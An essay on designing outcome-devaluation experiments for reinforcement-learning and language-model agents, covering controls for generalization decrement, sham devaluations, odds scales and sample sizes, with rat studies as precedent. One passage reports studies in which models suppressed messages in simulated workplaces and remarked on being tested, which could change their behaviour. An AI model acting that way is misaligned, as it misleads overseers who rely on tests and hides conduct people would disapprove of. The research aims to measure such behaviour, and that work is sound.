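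An added text can change a language model's ratings by itself. Wekenborg and colleagues induced states such as sadness in language models and then gave them a written mindfulness exercise, after which the models rated those states as less intense. The exercise also lowered the ratings of models in which the researchers had induced nothing, by more than half. Without this comparison, the whole fall in the first group's ratings would have looked like relief from the induced states.

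A language model's pretraining text includes material about habits and experiments on them, so the model may behave as that material would lead a reader to expect. Schulz and Scheuber control for this with a told copy, which is the same agent before the experiment's training, given a description of the training history. If the told copy shows the same pattern as the trained agent, the result may reflect the description rather than changes that training made to the weights. If it does not, training did something the description could not, provided that the copy can use such a description on a separate task.

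Comparing the trained agent with a told copy cannot reveal generalization decrement, though. If both respond less when feedback stops, they may have taken the outcome's lower value into account, or the missing feedback may have disturbed them. A difference between the two could also come from the long description, which is itself an unusual context.

Schulz and Scheuber list nine alternative explanations that a study should exclude, and an unfamiliar test context is not among them. These four come closest:

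| Explanation on the list | How the study excludes it | Why generalization decrement can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features: a trained state appears only with the format or wording of its training data | Show the change in other formats | Other formats may be even less familiar |
| Response style: the score reflects how the model handles the answer format | Report refusals and off-task replies, and recalculate without them | The agent may stay on task and respond less |
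| General damage: the treatment made the agent worse at everything | Show that unrelated abilities are intact | The altered test may disturb only the trained response |
| Training mechanics: the training procedure itself caused the change | Use a control with the same training steps on neutral data, and test outside the training conditions | The control may never meet the altered test, and leaving the training conditions can cause a decrement |

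They may have omitted generalization decrement because they list only alternative explanations under which the result reflects no human process at all, and machines may well share generalization decrement with animals and people. Their requirement to run the copies under the same conditions partly makes up for the omission, as long as it applies to every change in the test.

Schulz and Scheuber put most weight on silencing because it changes the network but not the text, which avoids the altered context. However, silencing may be difficult to do. Arghal and colleagues tried to change their agent's next move by replacing its internal activity with activity from a maze in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. The move never changed in 456 attempts when they replaced the activity in one layer at a time, and changed only when they replaced it in all layers at once. Schulz and Scheuber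 also note that few current networks have goal-directed and habitual parts that an experimenter can tell apart.

Finding the outcome's value inside the network would not settle the question either. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo and Pan (2026) decoded the relative values of an agent's possible actions from its internal activity, even when the agent preferred a worse action. Changing the activity along the direction that encoded those values had limited and inconsistent effects on the agent's choices. An agent that keeps collecting keys for worthless chests may therefore still represent the keys' low value.

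### The size of a spurious effect

Language-model agents handle some irrelevant changes better than others. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on customer-service tasks and general tasks such as web research. They changed the format of data and the names in tools, made tools fail at random, and paraphrased every instruction in five ways. Most models did nearly as well with the new formats and failing tools, but paraphrases hurt some models much more than others. These scores count completed tasks, so they would not show whether an agent reached the same result through different choices.

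*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that a product's position on the page affected what shopping agents bought. The effect was still economically meaningful when researchers told the agents to ignore position and prioritize price.

In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a language model labelled text using five versions of a prompt that were meant to be equivalent. Rearranging the clauses shifted the results by 8.4 to 28.1 percentage points compared with the other versions. Turning verbs into nouns shifted them by 16.5 points from the original, while using synonyms made no significant difference. These figures are only a rough guide to how agents might respond to altered tasks, because labelling a text is different from acting in a maze.

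Raw percentages can be misleading here, as they can with softmax policies, so Järviniemi and colleagues measure effects as changes in the odds, which are p/(1 − p) for an action with probability p. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 33% to 50%, but raises a rate of 96% only to 98%. A shift of 28.1 percentage points means the odds changed by a factor of at least 3.2. For shifts of 16.5 and 8.4 points, the minimum factors are 1.9 and 1.4. The table applies these minimum factors to an agent whose outcome keeps its full value.

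| Responding in the training context | After an 8.4-point rewording | After a 16.5-point rewording | After a 28.1-point rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| 70% | 63% | 55% | 42% |
| 50% | 42% | 34% | 24% |

A single rewording could therefore produce a spurious devaluation effect of 3 to 16 percentage points in an agent that responds 90% of the time, and about 7 to 28 points in one that responds 70% of the time. The useless key in the two-path maze roughly doubled the odds of taking its path, if the agent otherwise had no preference, which is about as large an effect as turning verbs into nouns had.

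A fall from nine keys in ten to four in ten divides the odds by 13.5, which is too large a change for any one of these rewordings to explain. But a devaluation test often changes several things at once. In the statistical model that Järviniemi and colleagues use, the effects of separate changes on the odds multiply. Two changes as disruptive as the worst rewording would take an agent from 90% to 47%, and three would take it to 22%. This is a pessimistic case because it assumes every change lowers responding.

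Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces and similar settings, and recorded how often the models did something that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message. Adding irrelevant material to the setting made Anthropic's models do this more often and Meta's less often, while Google's hardly changed. As with the Atari agents, the effect of a change on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

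The same experiment also varied whether the disapproved action would achieve its purpose, which should matter to an agent that acts for the sake of an outcome. This change had a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the models' behaviour, but they add that the change was often subtle and that the models may not have understood it as intended. An effect this small would be easy to confuse with the effect of a rewording.

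Experimenters can measure how much wording affects the model they are testing. *Framing Matters* (2026) compares how often a model's decision flips when the framing changes with how often it flips when a paraphrase keeps the framing. Compared with paraphrases, value-laden narration raised the flip rate by 21 percentage points, while more vivid narration did not raise it. A devaluation test can likewise compare announcing that the chests are worthless with paraphrasing the rules while the chests keep their value. Because flips can go in either direction, the experimenter should also check that the announcement reduces key collecting more than the paraphrases do.

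A strange test may also make an agent suspect that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that several changes to the setting affected how often Claude 4.5 models remarked on being tested, including changes to whether an action would work and whether people would review it. A maze in which chests never open and rewards go unreported might also make the agent suspicious, and it might collect fewer keys for that reason. Experimenters can look for such remarks in the agent's written reasoning, but some developers provide only a summary of that reasoning or none of it.

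## Matched-context controls

A matched-context control is an agent that takes the same altered test without having its outcome devalued. Psychologists compare either separate groups of animals or separate tests of the same animal. With a trained network, the experimenter can compare identical copies.

### Four cells from one network

The full design crosses the test context (familiar or altered) with the outcome (valued or devalued). The experimenter trains one network and copies it. One copy goes through the devaluation phase, in which open chests give no reward. The other goes through a sham devaluation with the same pictures, length and procedure, but open chests still give a reward. The experimenter then turns learning off and tests each copy in both contexts. Both copies should see gold and grey chests during their phase, because rats sometimes fail to apply an aversion outside the place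 where they acquired it, and networks may do the same.

The test should measure the agent's response before any expected reward fails to arrive. Suppose each test episode brings the agent to a junction with a key down one corridor and nothing down the other, and ends as soon as the agent turns. No chest has failed to open by then, so the familiar context stays close to training and the agent cannot learn during the test that the chests are shut. The table shows how often two hypothetical agents turn towards the key.

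| | Familiar, valued | Familiar, devalued | Altered, valued | Altered, devalued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-blind agent | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Value-tracking agent | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The value-blind agent turns towards the key in 95% of episodes when the chests are gold and give reward. Its rate stays at 95% when gold chests stop giving reward, because its rule does not depend on a chest's value. In the altered mazes its rate is 60%, whether or not the chests give reward. The value-tracking agent also has a baseline rate of 95%. Its rate is 80% when the mazes are familiar but the chests are worthless, 60% when the mazes are altered but the chests still give reward, and 24% when the mazes are altered and the chests are worthless.

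Generalization decrement is the difference between the familiar and altered contexts when the outcome keeps its value. It is 0.35 for both agents. Value tracking is the difference between a valued and a devalued outcome within one context. It is zero in both contexts for the value-blind agent. For the value-tracking agent, it is 0.15 in the familiar context and 0.36 in the altered one.

Comparing an agent's training record with its behaviour after devaluation in the altered mazes confounds the effect of value with generalization decrement. The value-blind agent falls from 0.95 to 0.60 entirely because of generalization decrement, but an experimenter relying on this comparison would conclude that it was collecting keys for the sake of the chests. The value-tracking agent falls from 0.95 to 0.24. The experimenter would correctly conclude that value affects this agent's behaviour, but would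 attribute the full fall of 0.71 to value, although the altered context alone accounts for 0.35. No threshold for a "large enough" fall would repair the comparison, because the value-blind agent's fall is more than twice as large as the real effect of value on the value-tracking agent in familiar mazes.

The familiar cells are necessary because a change of context can alter what controls an action, as it seems to have done in some of the rats with long training. An agent with rates of 0.95 and 0.95 in the familiar mazes and 0.60 and 0.24 in the altered ones would appear to track the chests' value if it were tested only in the altered mazes, but their value would not affect its behaviour in the mazes it was trained on.

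### The scale problem

The value-tracking agent appears equally sensitive to value in both contexts, although devaluation lowers its choice probability by 0.15 in the familiar mazes and 0.36 in the altered ones. The odds fall from 19 to 1 (0.95 against 0.05) to 4 to 1 in the familiar mazes, and from 1.5 to 1 to about 0.32 to 1 in the altered mazes. Devaluation therefore divides the odds by 4.75 in each context, which lowers the log-odds by ln 4.75, or 1.56. With two actions, the log-odds equal the gap between the scores, so devaluation reduces that gap by the same amount in both contexts. The probability falls further in the altered mazes because the same change in log-odds moves a probability near one half much more than one near 0 or 1.

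In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) argued that a response probability is interesting only as evidence about some underlying quantity, so researchers must specify how the two are related before interpreting an interaction. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) returned to the point with examples from research on forgetting and ageing.

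The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion. In a simulated example from Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a mentoring programme lowers the share of staff who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. The effect is larger on site in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but larger among remote workers in log-odds (1.46 against 0.59). Percentage points are the right scale for a company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible. Similarly, probabilities are the right scale for someone who wants to know how many useless keys an agent will collect, while log-odds are usually better for working out how its policy combines value and context. Rohrer and Arslan recommend reporting results on every scale a researcher could justify.

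Some patterns do not depend on the scale. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review, calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the scale makes the two effects additive, and notes that no transformation can remove a reversal. A transformation also cannot remove an effect that is present in one context and exactly zero in another, because equal rates remain equal on any scale. *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats* comes close to this case, since the rats became insensitive to devaluation in a place they associated with junk food. The effect of devaluation differed significantly across three contexts (p = 0.033) while overall pressing did not, so the curve of the scale is unlikely to explain the difference.

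Using log-odds also requires an assumption, because the two effects add up on that scale only if the altered context takes a fixed amount off the score gap. If the context shrinks the features instead, it scales the gap down by a constant factor. The valued gap in the example falls from 2.94 to 0.41, which is 14% of its size. Shrinking the devalued gap of 1.39 by the same factor leaves 0.19, which gives a rate of 0.55 instead of 0.24. Devaluation would then lower the rate in the altered mazes by only 0.05, or 0.21 in log-odds, although the agent took value into account just as it did before. Detecting this difference reliably would take more than a thousand episodes per cell, compared with about 26 for the fall from 0.60 to 0.24. A matched comparison in a very disruptive context can therefore fail to detect that an agent tracks value.

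Gotthardt and Steglich (2026), in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, describe a related problem in models of friendship formation, which also use a softmax rule. The coefficients depend partly on how much variation the model leaves unexplained, so comparing them directly between data sets is usually inappropriate. The same caution applies to log-odds from networks that differ in how randomly they act.

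The response also has to be a single choice. Suppose that devaluation reduces the score gap by 1 at every step, from 4 to 3 in the familiar context and from 2 to 1 in the altered one. The chance of ten correct steps in a row then falls from 0.83 to 0.62 in the familiar context and from 0.28 to 0.04 in the altered one. These falls are 1.1 and 2.1 in log-odds, although the change per step was identical. An experimenter who counts collected keys could therefore find an interaction that does not exist in the individual choices. When the agent has more than two moves, the log of the ratio of the trained move's probability to that of one named alternative still equals the difference between their scores.

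### Floors and ceilings

If the altered context nearly abolishes the response, there is little left for devaluation to reduce. An agent with a response rate of 0.02 in the altered mazes would fall to 0.004 after losing the same 1.56 in log-odds. Over 200 episodes, it would turn towards the key about once instead of four times, and the experimenter might conclude that value made no difference. A memory experiment in *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* had this problem. After a week, 9 of the 20 participants in the group with the least practice remembered nothing, which might have concealed faster forgetting in that group. Log-odds do not help when a count is zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

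Ceiling effects cause the same problem in the familiar context. An agent with a score gap of 8 turns towards the key 99.97% of the time, and when the gap shrinks by 1.56, it still does so 99.8% of the time.

One remedy is to choose a milder alteration, such as fading the chests only partly to grey, so that the control copy responds at a middling rate. Experimenters can also read the action probabilities directly from the policy. This lets them distinguish a probability of 0.02 from one of 0.004, which would take thousands of episodes if they counted actions instead. They should read the probabilities at the same junctions for every copy, because copies that behave differently reach different places.

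### Networks as the sample

A million test episodes from one trained network are still observations of a single agent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for counting such observations as independent, and recommends reducing each independent run to one number before calculating any statistics. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to an individual rat, and an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies. Many episodes in varied mazes can therefore show whether one agent tracks value, but testing a claim about its training method requires a sample of independently trained networks.

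In a devaluation test, each network should contribute one figure per question, such as the difference in log-odds between its devalued and sham copies in the altered mazes, because its four cells are not independent observations. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) likewise treats the random seed that starts a training run as the independent unit, however many interventions the researchers make on the resulting network.

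Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives an idea of the numbers required. He trained 30 pairs of agents to pick up a ball in a small gridworld, one of each pair with a recurrent memory and one without, and separated the sources of variation in their scores. For a paired comparison, the number of networks needed to detect a true difference δ with 80% probability is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V/δ²

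V = σ²(network) + σ²(network × maze)/m + σ²(noise)/(m·r)

where m is the number of test mazes and r the number of runs in each. More episodes reduce only the last two terms of V, so they cannot compensate for having few networks. In his task, about ten pairs were enough to detect a gap of 10 percentage points. By the same formula, a gap of 5 points would need about forty. Devaluation effects may vary more or less between networks than his scores did, so an experimenter would need a pilot study to estimate V.

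He also found that a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task was a poor measure. Chance in the evaluation accounted for 76% of the variation in verdicts, and detecting the 10-point gap with this measure would have taken about a hundred pairs. Experimenters should therefore report the size of each network's devaluation effect instead of counting the networks that passed.

One of his tests suits small samples. It tries every combination of signs for the networks' differences and calculates how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Five networks give 32 combinations, so even if all five differences have the same sign, the lowest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. With six networks, it is 2/64, or 0.03.

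A non-significant difference is not enough to support a claim that an agent is value-blind. In an equivalence test, the experimenter decides in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.3 in log-odds, and checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) applies such tests to collections of trained networks. One collection contains 25 language models from separate pretraining runs, each with five fine-tuned versions. The paper uses one version per pretraining run because versions from the same run are not independent. Most experiments on language-model agents start from a single pretrained model, so their conclusions apply only to that model.

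Averages can also hide networks in which the devaluation failed. *The evaluation of devaluation* found that, among 107 people, those for whom devaluation had worked less well were more likely to look habitual. The experimenter should therefore test each network and its sham copy separately by offering them open chests, which the sham copy should still accept.

### Building a sham devaluation

Psychologists often make a sham devaluation by presenting the same ingredients separately. In Bouton's experiments, reviewed in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, control rats received the pellets and the toxin on different days. When the devaluation is a large meal, the sham is a meal of another food. In *Orbital Frontal Cortex Projections to Secondary Motor Cortex Mediate Exploitation*, mice fed freely for an hour before each of two tests, once on the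 food they had worked for and once on another familiar food, in an order that varied between mice. The two meals may still differ in size. The mice in *Regulation of actions and habits by ventral hippocampal trkB* ate more of the reward pellets than of ordinary chow, so the researchers added a third feeding condition.

Networks allow a closer match. Schulz and Scheuber describe an earlier experiment on learned helplessness in which they duplicated a small language model and matched the two copies in their actions and total rewards. Only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. In all sixteen pairs, that copy learned a new task faster afterwards.

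To control for altered observations, the sham copy should see the same grey chests as the devalued copy, equally often and from the same positions, but its chests should give reward. The devalued copy would otherwise learn to avoid its worthless chests and so see fewer of them. The experimenter can prevent most of this difference by starting each episode beside an open chest and ending it a few steps later.

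Reward is harder to match, because a phase in which chests give reward contains more reward than one in which they do not. Only the devalued copy would then experience a long run of zeros, and an entropy bonus would push it towards random choice more strongly than it pushed the sham copy. The separate-days procedure suggests giving both copies some episodes with chests and some without. The devalued copy receives rewards only in the episodes without chests, and the sham copy receives the same number only in the episodes with them. Separate episodes are safer than delayed rewards within one episode, because with a discount factor of 0.999 a chest still gets 95% of the credit for a reward that arrives fifty steps later. The copies still differ in that the devalued copy has learned that places without chests give reward, so every test maze should contain chests. During the test, both copies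 must receive the same reward input, whether a zero, a blank or a borrowed value.

Episodes in both phases need the same number of steps, time limits and memory resets. Reveron-Fonseca's results show why the number of steps matters for a recurrent agent. His agents with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than those without. On new maps, however, a memory-free network of the same size came within 3.3 points of the recurrent one when he gave it the current time step. He could also read the time step from the recurrent network's hidden state. Two copies of a recurrent agent that reach the junction after different numbers of steps may therefore choose differently even if they see the same picture.

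An outcome's value can also change with time. In one task, the reward for picking up a ball at step t was 1 − 0.9t/32, so the ball was worth 0.78 at step 8 and 0.33 at step 24. An agent that tracks value could reasonably pursue the ball less late in such an episode. If the altered context puts the junction later, the ball is worth less in the altered-valued cell than in the familiar-valued cell, and the difference between the cells is not purely generalization decrement. The experimenter can keep the reward and the time remaining constant, or restrict the conclusion to the comparison between the two altered cells.

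With a language-model agent, the sham is a text that matches the devaluation text in form and position. If the devalued copy reads that chests are now worth nothing, the sham copy might read that chests are still worth one point. This reminder may itself encourage the agent to collect keys, so the experimenter should try several wordings, including one that devalues an object absent from the maze. A told copy, which reads about a training history instead of going through it, serves a different purpose and cannot replace the sham.

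Since learning is on during both phases, the two copies should also start with the same stored experience and the same running statistics from training, which affect later updates. If the agent stores what it learned about the chests in its memory, the experimenter should restore that memory before each test episode, since clearing it would undo the devaluation. It is also useful to test an untouched copy of the original network. If the sham copy collects fewer keys than the untouched copy in familiar mazes, the phase itself impaired performance.

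### When the change of value has to be visible

A frozen network without memory always gives the same action probabilities for the same picture. It can therefore treat chests as valuable in one maze and worthless in another only if the mazes look different. In that case, no sham can match the pictures exactly, but the experimenter can balance the visual cue across copies.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* tested people who pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters unplugged one electrode in full view of the participants, which made the pedal for that wrist pointless. They unplugged the left electrode for half of the participants and the right for the others, so a general preference for one side could not be mistaken for an effect of value.

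In the gridworld, one copy of a network can learn that grey chests are worthless and blue ones are valuable, while another copy learns the reverse. Suppose grey by itself lowers the log-odds of turning towards the key by 0.8 more than blue does, and that losing the chests' value lowers them by v. The log-odds are then lower with worthless chests than with valuable ones by v + 0.8 in the first copy and v − 0.8 in the second, and the average of these differences is v. For an agent that ignores the chests' value, the differences are 0.8 and −0.8, so the average is zero. Averaging isolates v only if the effects of colour and value are additive, which depends on the choice of scale.

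Even when the colours are balanced, a copy of the agent can simply learn to move away from whichever colour stopped giving reward. If a worthless chest stands behind the key, avoiding the chest will look like losing interest in the key, so the chests should be equally far from both corridors. The agent should also learn what the colours mean with no keys present. If keys and worthless chests appear together in that phase, the agent can learn a fixed rule to leave keys alone when the chests are grey, and can follow it in the test without using the chests' value. When the colours cannot be balanced, a second trained action with its own outcome is another way to separate value from context.

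### Supplementary checks

Returning the agent to its training context can show that the devaluation phase did no lasting damage. If the devalued copy still responds less than the sham copy there, the altered context cannot explain the difference. However, recovery alone is a poor guide to whether an agent tracks value. In the invented example, the value-tracking agent recovers more, rising from 0.24 to 0.80, while the value-blind agent rises from 0.60 to 0.95. Bouton reports a similar pattern in rats that had stopped pressing in a second chamber because pressing no longer brought food there. Back in the training chamber, they pressed again whether their pressing had been goal-directed or habitual, and only the comparison with rats without an aversion distinguished the two. The check also fails if returning to the training context restores a cue indicating that the chests are good again.

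Raising the outcome's value rules out explanations in which anything unusual suppresses the response. If a more valuable chest adds 1.56 to the value-tracking agent's log-odds, its rate in the altered mazes rises from 0.60 to 0.88. That is still below the training rate of 0.95, so an experimenter without a matched control would see a fall and conclude that the agent had ignored the increase. In familiar mazes the rate can rise only from 0.95 to 0.99, which is easy to miss. A value-tracking agent may also show no change. Some training programs clip all rewards to a maximum of 1, so the agent would never receive the increase. If chests are the only source of reward, doubling their value does not change which action is best, and an agent that always takes the best action will behave as before. Conversely, further training with a larger reward may strengthen a value-blind habit of approaching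 whatever is in view, which could be mistaken for sensitivity to value. The sham copy therefore needs a phase with the same total reward, in which the extra reward does not come from chests. The experiment in which thirsty rats worked harder for sucrose only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty included a control of this kind.

Varying the context during training makes the later test less unfamiliar to the agent. If an agent has collected keys among chests of many colours and still stops when the chests lose their value, a new colour is unlikely to be the reason. This controls only for the kinds of change included in training, so an agent used to many colours may still falter when rewards stop. Varied training may also change the tendency that the experimenter wants to study. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents trained on more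 colours and shapes went on to pursue a wider range of objects. If some of the training mazes contain worthless chests, the agent can learn directly when to leave keys alone, so a value-blind policy could pass the test.

Experimenters can also measure how far the test inputs lie from the training data. If the network's internal features stay within their usual range, large effects of novelty are less plausible, but they remain possible because the policy may rely on the one feature that changed. Measuring only the images will also miss cases where familiar images appear at unusual times. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, the time step could be read from the recurrent state but not from the current observation, so for recurrent agents the measurement has to include the hidden state.

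A large distance between an agent's test inputs and its training inputs may result from value tracking. An agent that stops seeking keys because they have been devalued goes to places it seldom visited in training and receives unusual inputs there. The experimenter can avoid this problem by measuring the distance at the start of each episode, before the agent has moved, or along a fixed route. The most useful comparison is between the devalued copy and the sham copy in the altered mazes. If the devalued copy's inputs are further from training than the sham copy's before either has made a choice, the sham has failed to match the context.

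## Tests on non-devalued actions

A matched-context control compares two agents, but an experimenter can also compare two actions of the same agent, each trained with its own outcome. The experimenter makes one outcome worthless and tests both actions in the same context. The action whose outcome keeps its worth is the non-devalued action. Any loss of responding common to both actions cancels out, so a larger drop in the devalued action suggests that the agent tracks the outcome's value. The comparison also controls for a general loss of motivation, as in a rat that still feels unwell.

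### Bitter water and sour water

Colwill and Rescorla used this design in 1985 with rats that worked for food pellets and liquid sucrose. Rescorla (1990), in *Instrumental responses become associated with reinforcers that differ in one feature*, followed their procedure with two much more similar outcomes. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned water with a trace of bitter quinine, and the other earned water with a trace of sour hydrochloric acid. The rats made about 9 to 10 responses a minute, with no reliable difference between the flavours.

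Rescorla then removed the lever and chain, gave the rats one flavour of water and injected them with lithium chloride. The next day they received the other flavour without an injection. By the third round, they drank all of the safe flavour and refused the other after a single lick. In a ten-minute extinction test with both the lever and chain present, the rats made 34% of their responses on the action that had earned the devalued flavour, down from 50% at the end of training. The illness, the missing water and the days without a lever or chain were common to both actions, so they do not explain why the rats shifted from one action to the other.

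The simple difference in response rates was not significant (p between 0.05 and 0.10), largely because individual rats already preferred the lever or the chain. When Rescorla compared each rat's choices with its own earlier preference, the shift was clear (p < 0.01). Experimenters testing a trained network should likewise measure both actions before devaluation.

In a second experiment, Rescorla tried to raise the value of one flavour by mixing it with sucrose. The rats showed no preference on the first of four test days, but over the last two they performed the action for the sweetened flavour more often (p < 0.02). A decrement common to both actions would not produce that difference. Rescorla was cautious about the result because he had no independent check that the flavour had become more valuable. Giving the rats a flavour for free may also have suppressed the action that had earned it,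 and the sucrose may only have reduced that suppression.

### Counterbalancing

If lever pressing is easier to disrupt than chain pulling, and the lever always earns the devalued outcome, the disruption will look like sensitivity to value. Experimenters prevent this by counterbalancing, or varying the assignments so that each action and each outcome plays each role equally often. Rescorla (1996), in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments*, trained half of the rats to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sucrose, and trained the other half with the outcomes swapped. Rescorla also devalued pellets for half of the rats and sucrose for the rest. In one experiment, the rats responded somewhat faster for pellets than for sucrose, though not reliably. Had Rescorla devalued only sucrose, that difference would have added to the apparent effect of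 devaluation.

Experimenters can also devalue each outcome in turn for the same animal. Halbout, Liu and Ostlund (2016), in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, trained 30 rats to press one lever for grain pellets and another for chocolate pellets. The rats ate one food freely for an hour and then had both levers for five minutes without reward. After a day of retraining, they took the test again with the other food devalued. They pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten (p < 0.001), and earlier cocaine injections did not significantly change this effect.

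Halbout and colleagues explain that the rats had earned both foods in the chamber, so the chamber by itself was unlikely to make them favour one lever over the other. In tasks with only one reward, however, an earlier study found that exposing rats to the chamber without food before the test could eliminate the effect of devaluation. When there is only one action, a fall in responding may therefore depend on what the animal expects from the chamber.

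Researchers often summarise these tests with a devaluation index, which *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* defines as

(V − D)/(V + D)

where V is the number of presses on the lever for the valued outcome and D the number on the lever for the devalued one. Rescorla's average of 66% against 34% gives an index of 0.32. The index ignores any loss that reduces both actions in proportion. Twenty presses against ten gives the same figure as four against two, so experimenters should also report the separate counts, which show how much the altered context disrupted the agent.

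### Keys for chests, coins for a shop

Suppose the gridworld also contains coins, which the agent can spend at a shop. Opening a chest and buying something at the shop each give a reward of 1. For half of the networks, the experimenter swaps the roles, so that coins open chests and the shop accepts keys. The swap does not conflict with prior learning in a network that has never seen either object.

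The experimenter then makes two copies of each network. In the devaluation phase, both copies visit open chests and a stocked shop, with no keys or coins present. One copy receives rewards only from the shop and the other only from the chests. Both copies can therefore receive the same total reward, without the extra episodes that a simple sham devaluation needs. Copying also removes the need to retrain the network between tests.

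The test again uses junctions with one empty corridor. The other corridor holds a key in some episodes and a coin in others. Suppose the agent turned towards each object 90% of the time before the devaluation, and that the altered context alone lowers this to 80%. After the chests become worthless, a value-blind agent turns towards both keys and coins 80% of the time. A value-tracking agent might turn towards coins 80% of the time and keys only 50%. An experimenter who tested only keys would see both agents turn towards them less often than before.

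The two copies also allow for lasting differences between the actions. Let D be the difference in log-odds between turning towards coins and turning towards keys in the altered context when both outcomes are valuable, and let v be the loss in log-odds when an outcome becomes worthless. The difference between coins and keys is then

chests worthless: D + v

shop worthless: D − v

Half the difference between these two lines is v, whatever D is. As with the balanced colours, this works only if the effects are additive. Both outcomes must also matter equally to the agent.

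The design may also change the agent. Halbout and colleagues point out that rats trained on two actions with different outcomes in the same chamber tend to remain goal-directed even after long training. Training with a single action more readily produces a habit. If networks behave similarly, an agent trained only on keys might not track value even if one trained on keys and coins does.

### When the alteration affects only one action's cues

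The comparison between devalued and non-devalued actions fails if the experimenter changes only the appearance of the devalued outcome. Suppose the worthless chests turn grey while the shop looks the same. A value-blind network that responds to keys only when gold chests are in view may drop from 0.90 to 0.50 on keys and stay at 0.90 on coins, which is the selective fall that value tracking predicts. The experimenter can detect this error by testing a sham copy that has learned that grey chests still give reward.

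| Chests in the test | Value-blind network: keys | Value-blind network: coins | Value-tracking network: keys | Value-tracking network: coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and valuable | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Grey and worthless | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Grey and valuable (sham) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The networks differ only in the sham test. In this example, the colour alone does not change the value-tracking network's rate. If it lowered the rate to 0.70, the effect of value would be the fall from 0.70 to 0.50.

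Counterbalancing does not remove this error. If the shop turns grey whenever it is worthless, the calculation with two copies gives v plus the effect of the colour. For the value-blind network in the table, v is zero, but the calculation would give 2.2 in log-odds, provided a grey shop disrupted coins as much as grey chests disrupted keys.

Turning both the chests and the shop grey in every test helps only if the change disrupts both actions equally. An agent may recognise chests by their colour and the shop by its shape, so the experimenter still has to measure the effect with a sham copy. If the agent can learn the new values during the devaluation phase, it is simpler to leave all the colours unchanged. With a language-model agent, the experimenter can pair the announcement about chests with a matching sentence saying that goods from the shop keep their value, then swap the roles of the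 chests and the shop in another copy.

Something similar may happen in rats when a food is devalued by letting them eat their fill of it. A sound that signals a particular food normally makes a rat press the lever that earned that food more than another lever. Earlier experiments found that this effect persists after rats learn an aversion to the food's taste, so it does not seem to depend on the food's current value. Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, found that the effect disappeared after rats spent an hour drinking the liquid that the sound signalled. They suggest that repeated exposure temporarily makes the sound less able to remind rats of the liquid's taste.

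A large meal may change more than the value of the food, and the change may be specific to one outcome. If so, a second action that earns a different food cannot control for it. Two studies reported that a sound still affected lever pressing after a large meal, although Panayi and Killcross argue that differences in baseline pressing and competition between levers make those results hard to interpret. If satiety selectively reduces one action, experimenters can check the result by repeating the test with the food devalued by taste aversion instead.

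### Unequal training and unequal robustness

An altered context may disturb a heavily trained action less than a lightly trained one, because the heavily trained action has a large score gap. If the lightly trained action leads to the devalued outcome, the result looks like value tracking. If the heavily trained action leads to it instead, a real effect of value may be hard to see.

Two actions can be trained unequally even if they get the same number of episodes. If the agent can spend a coin sooner than it can use a key, discounting makes the coin worth more, so training pushes the agent more strongly towards coins. The experimenter should match the distances, the rewards and how often the agent meets each object, then check that the two score gaps are similar before devaluation.

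Rescorla corrected an imbalance of this kind in the fourth of the 1996 experiments. The rats learned two pairs of actions, and in the first three experiments the lever and chain received half as much training as the other pair. In the fourth, each pair had one session a day. Rescorla also halved the frequency of rewards for the lever and chain, because both earned rewards while only one action in the other pair did. Devaluation still reduced how often the rats performed the action that had earned the devalued outcome, in both groups of eight (p < 0.05 in each).

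A change in context can disrupt one action more than another, even when both have had equal training. For example, an overlong episode fills the display of carried keys, which may interfere with key collecting but barely affect coin collecting. Suppose this context lowers the rate of key collecting from 0.90 to 0.60 in a value-blind network, but lowers coin collecting only to 0.85. An experimenter who devalued only the chests would see a selective fall in key collecting. But the copy for which only the shop is worthless would show the same two rates, so its fall in key collecting could not be due to the value of the chests.

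The table adds a value-tracking network with the same weaknesses, in which losing an outcome's value lowers the log-odds by 1.

| | Keys, chests worthless | Coins, chests worthless | Keys, shop worthless | Coins, shop worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-blind network | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Value-tracking network | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

In the value-tracking network, keys remain less frequent than coins even when the shop is the worthless outcome. Checking only which action is less frequent would therefore miss the effect of value on coins. The calculation with two copies gives 1 for this network and 0 for the value-blind one.

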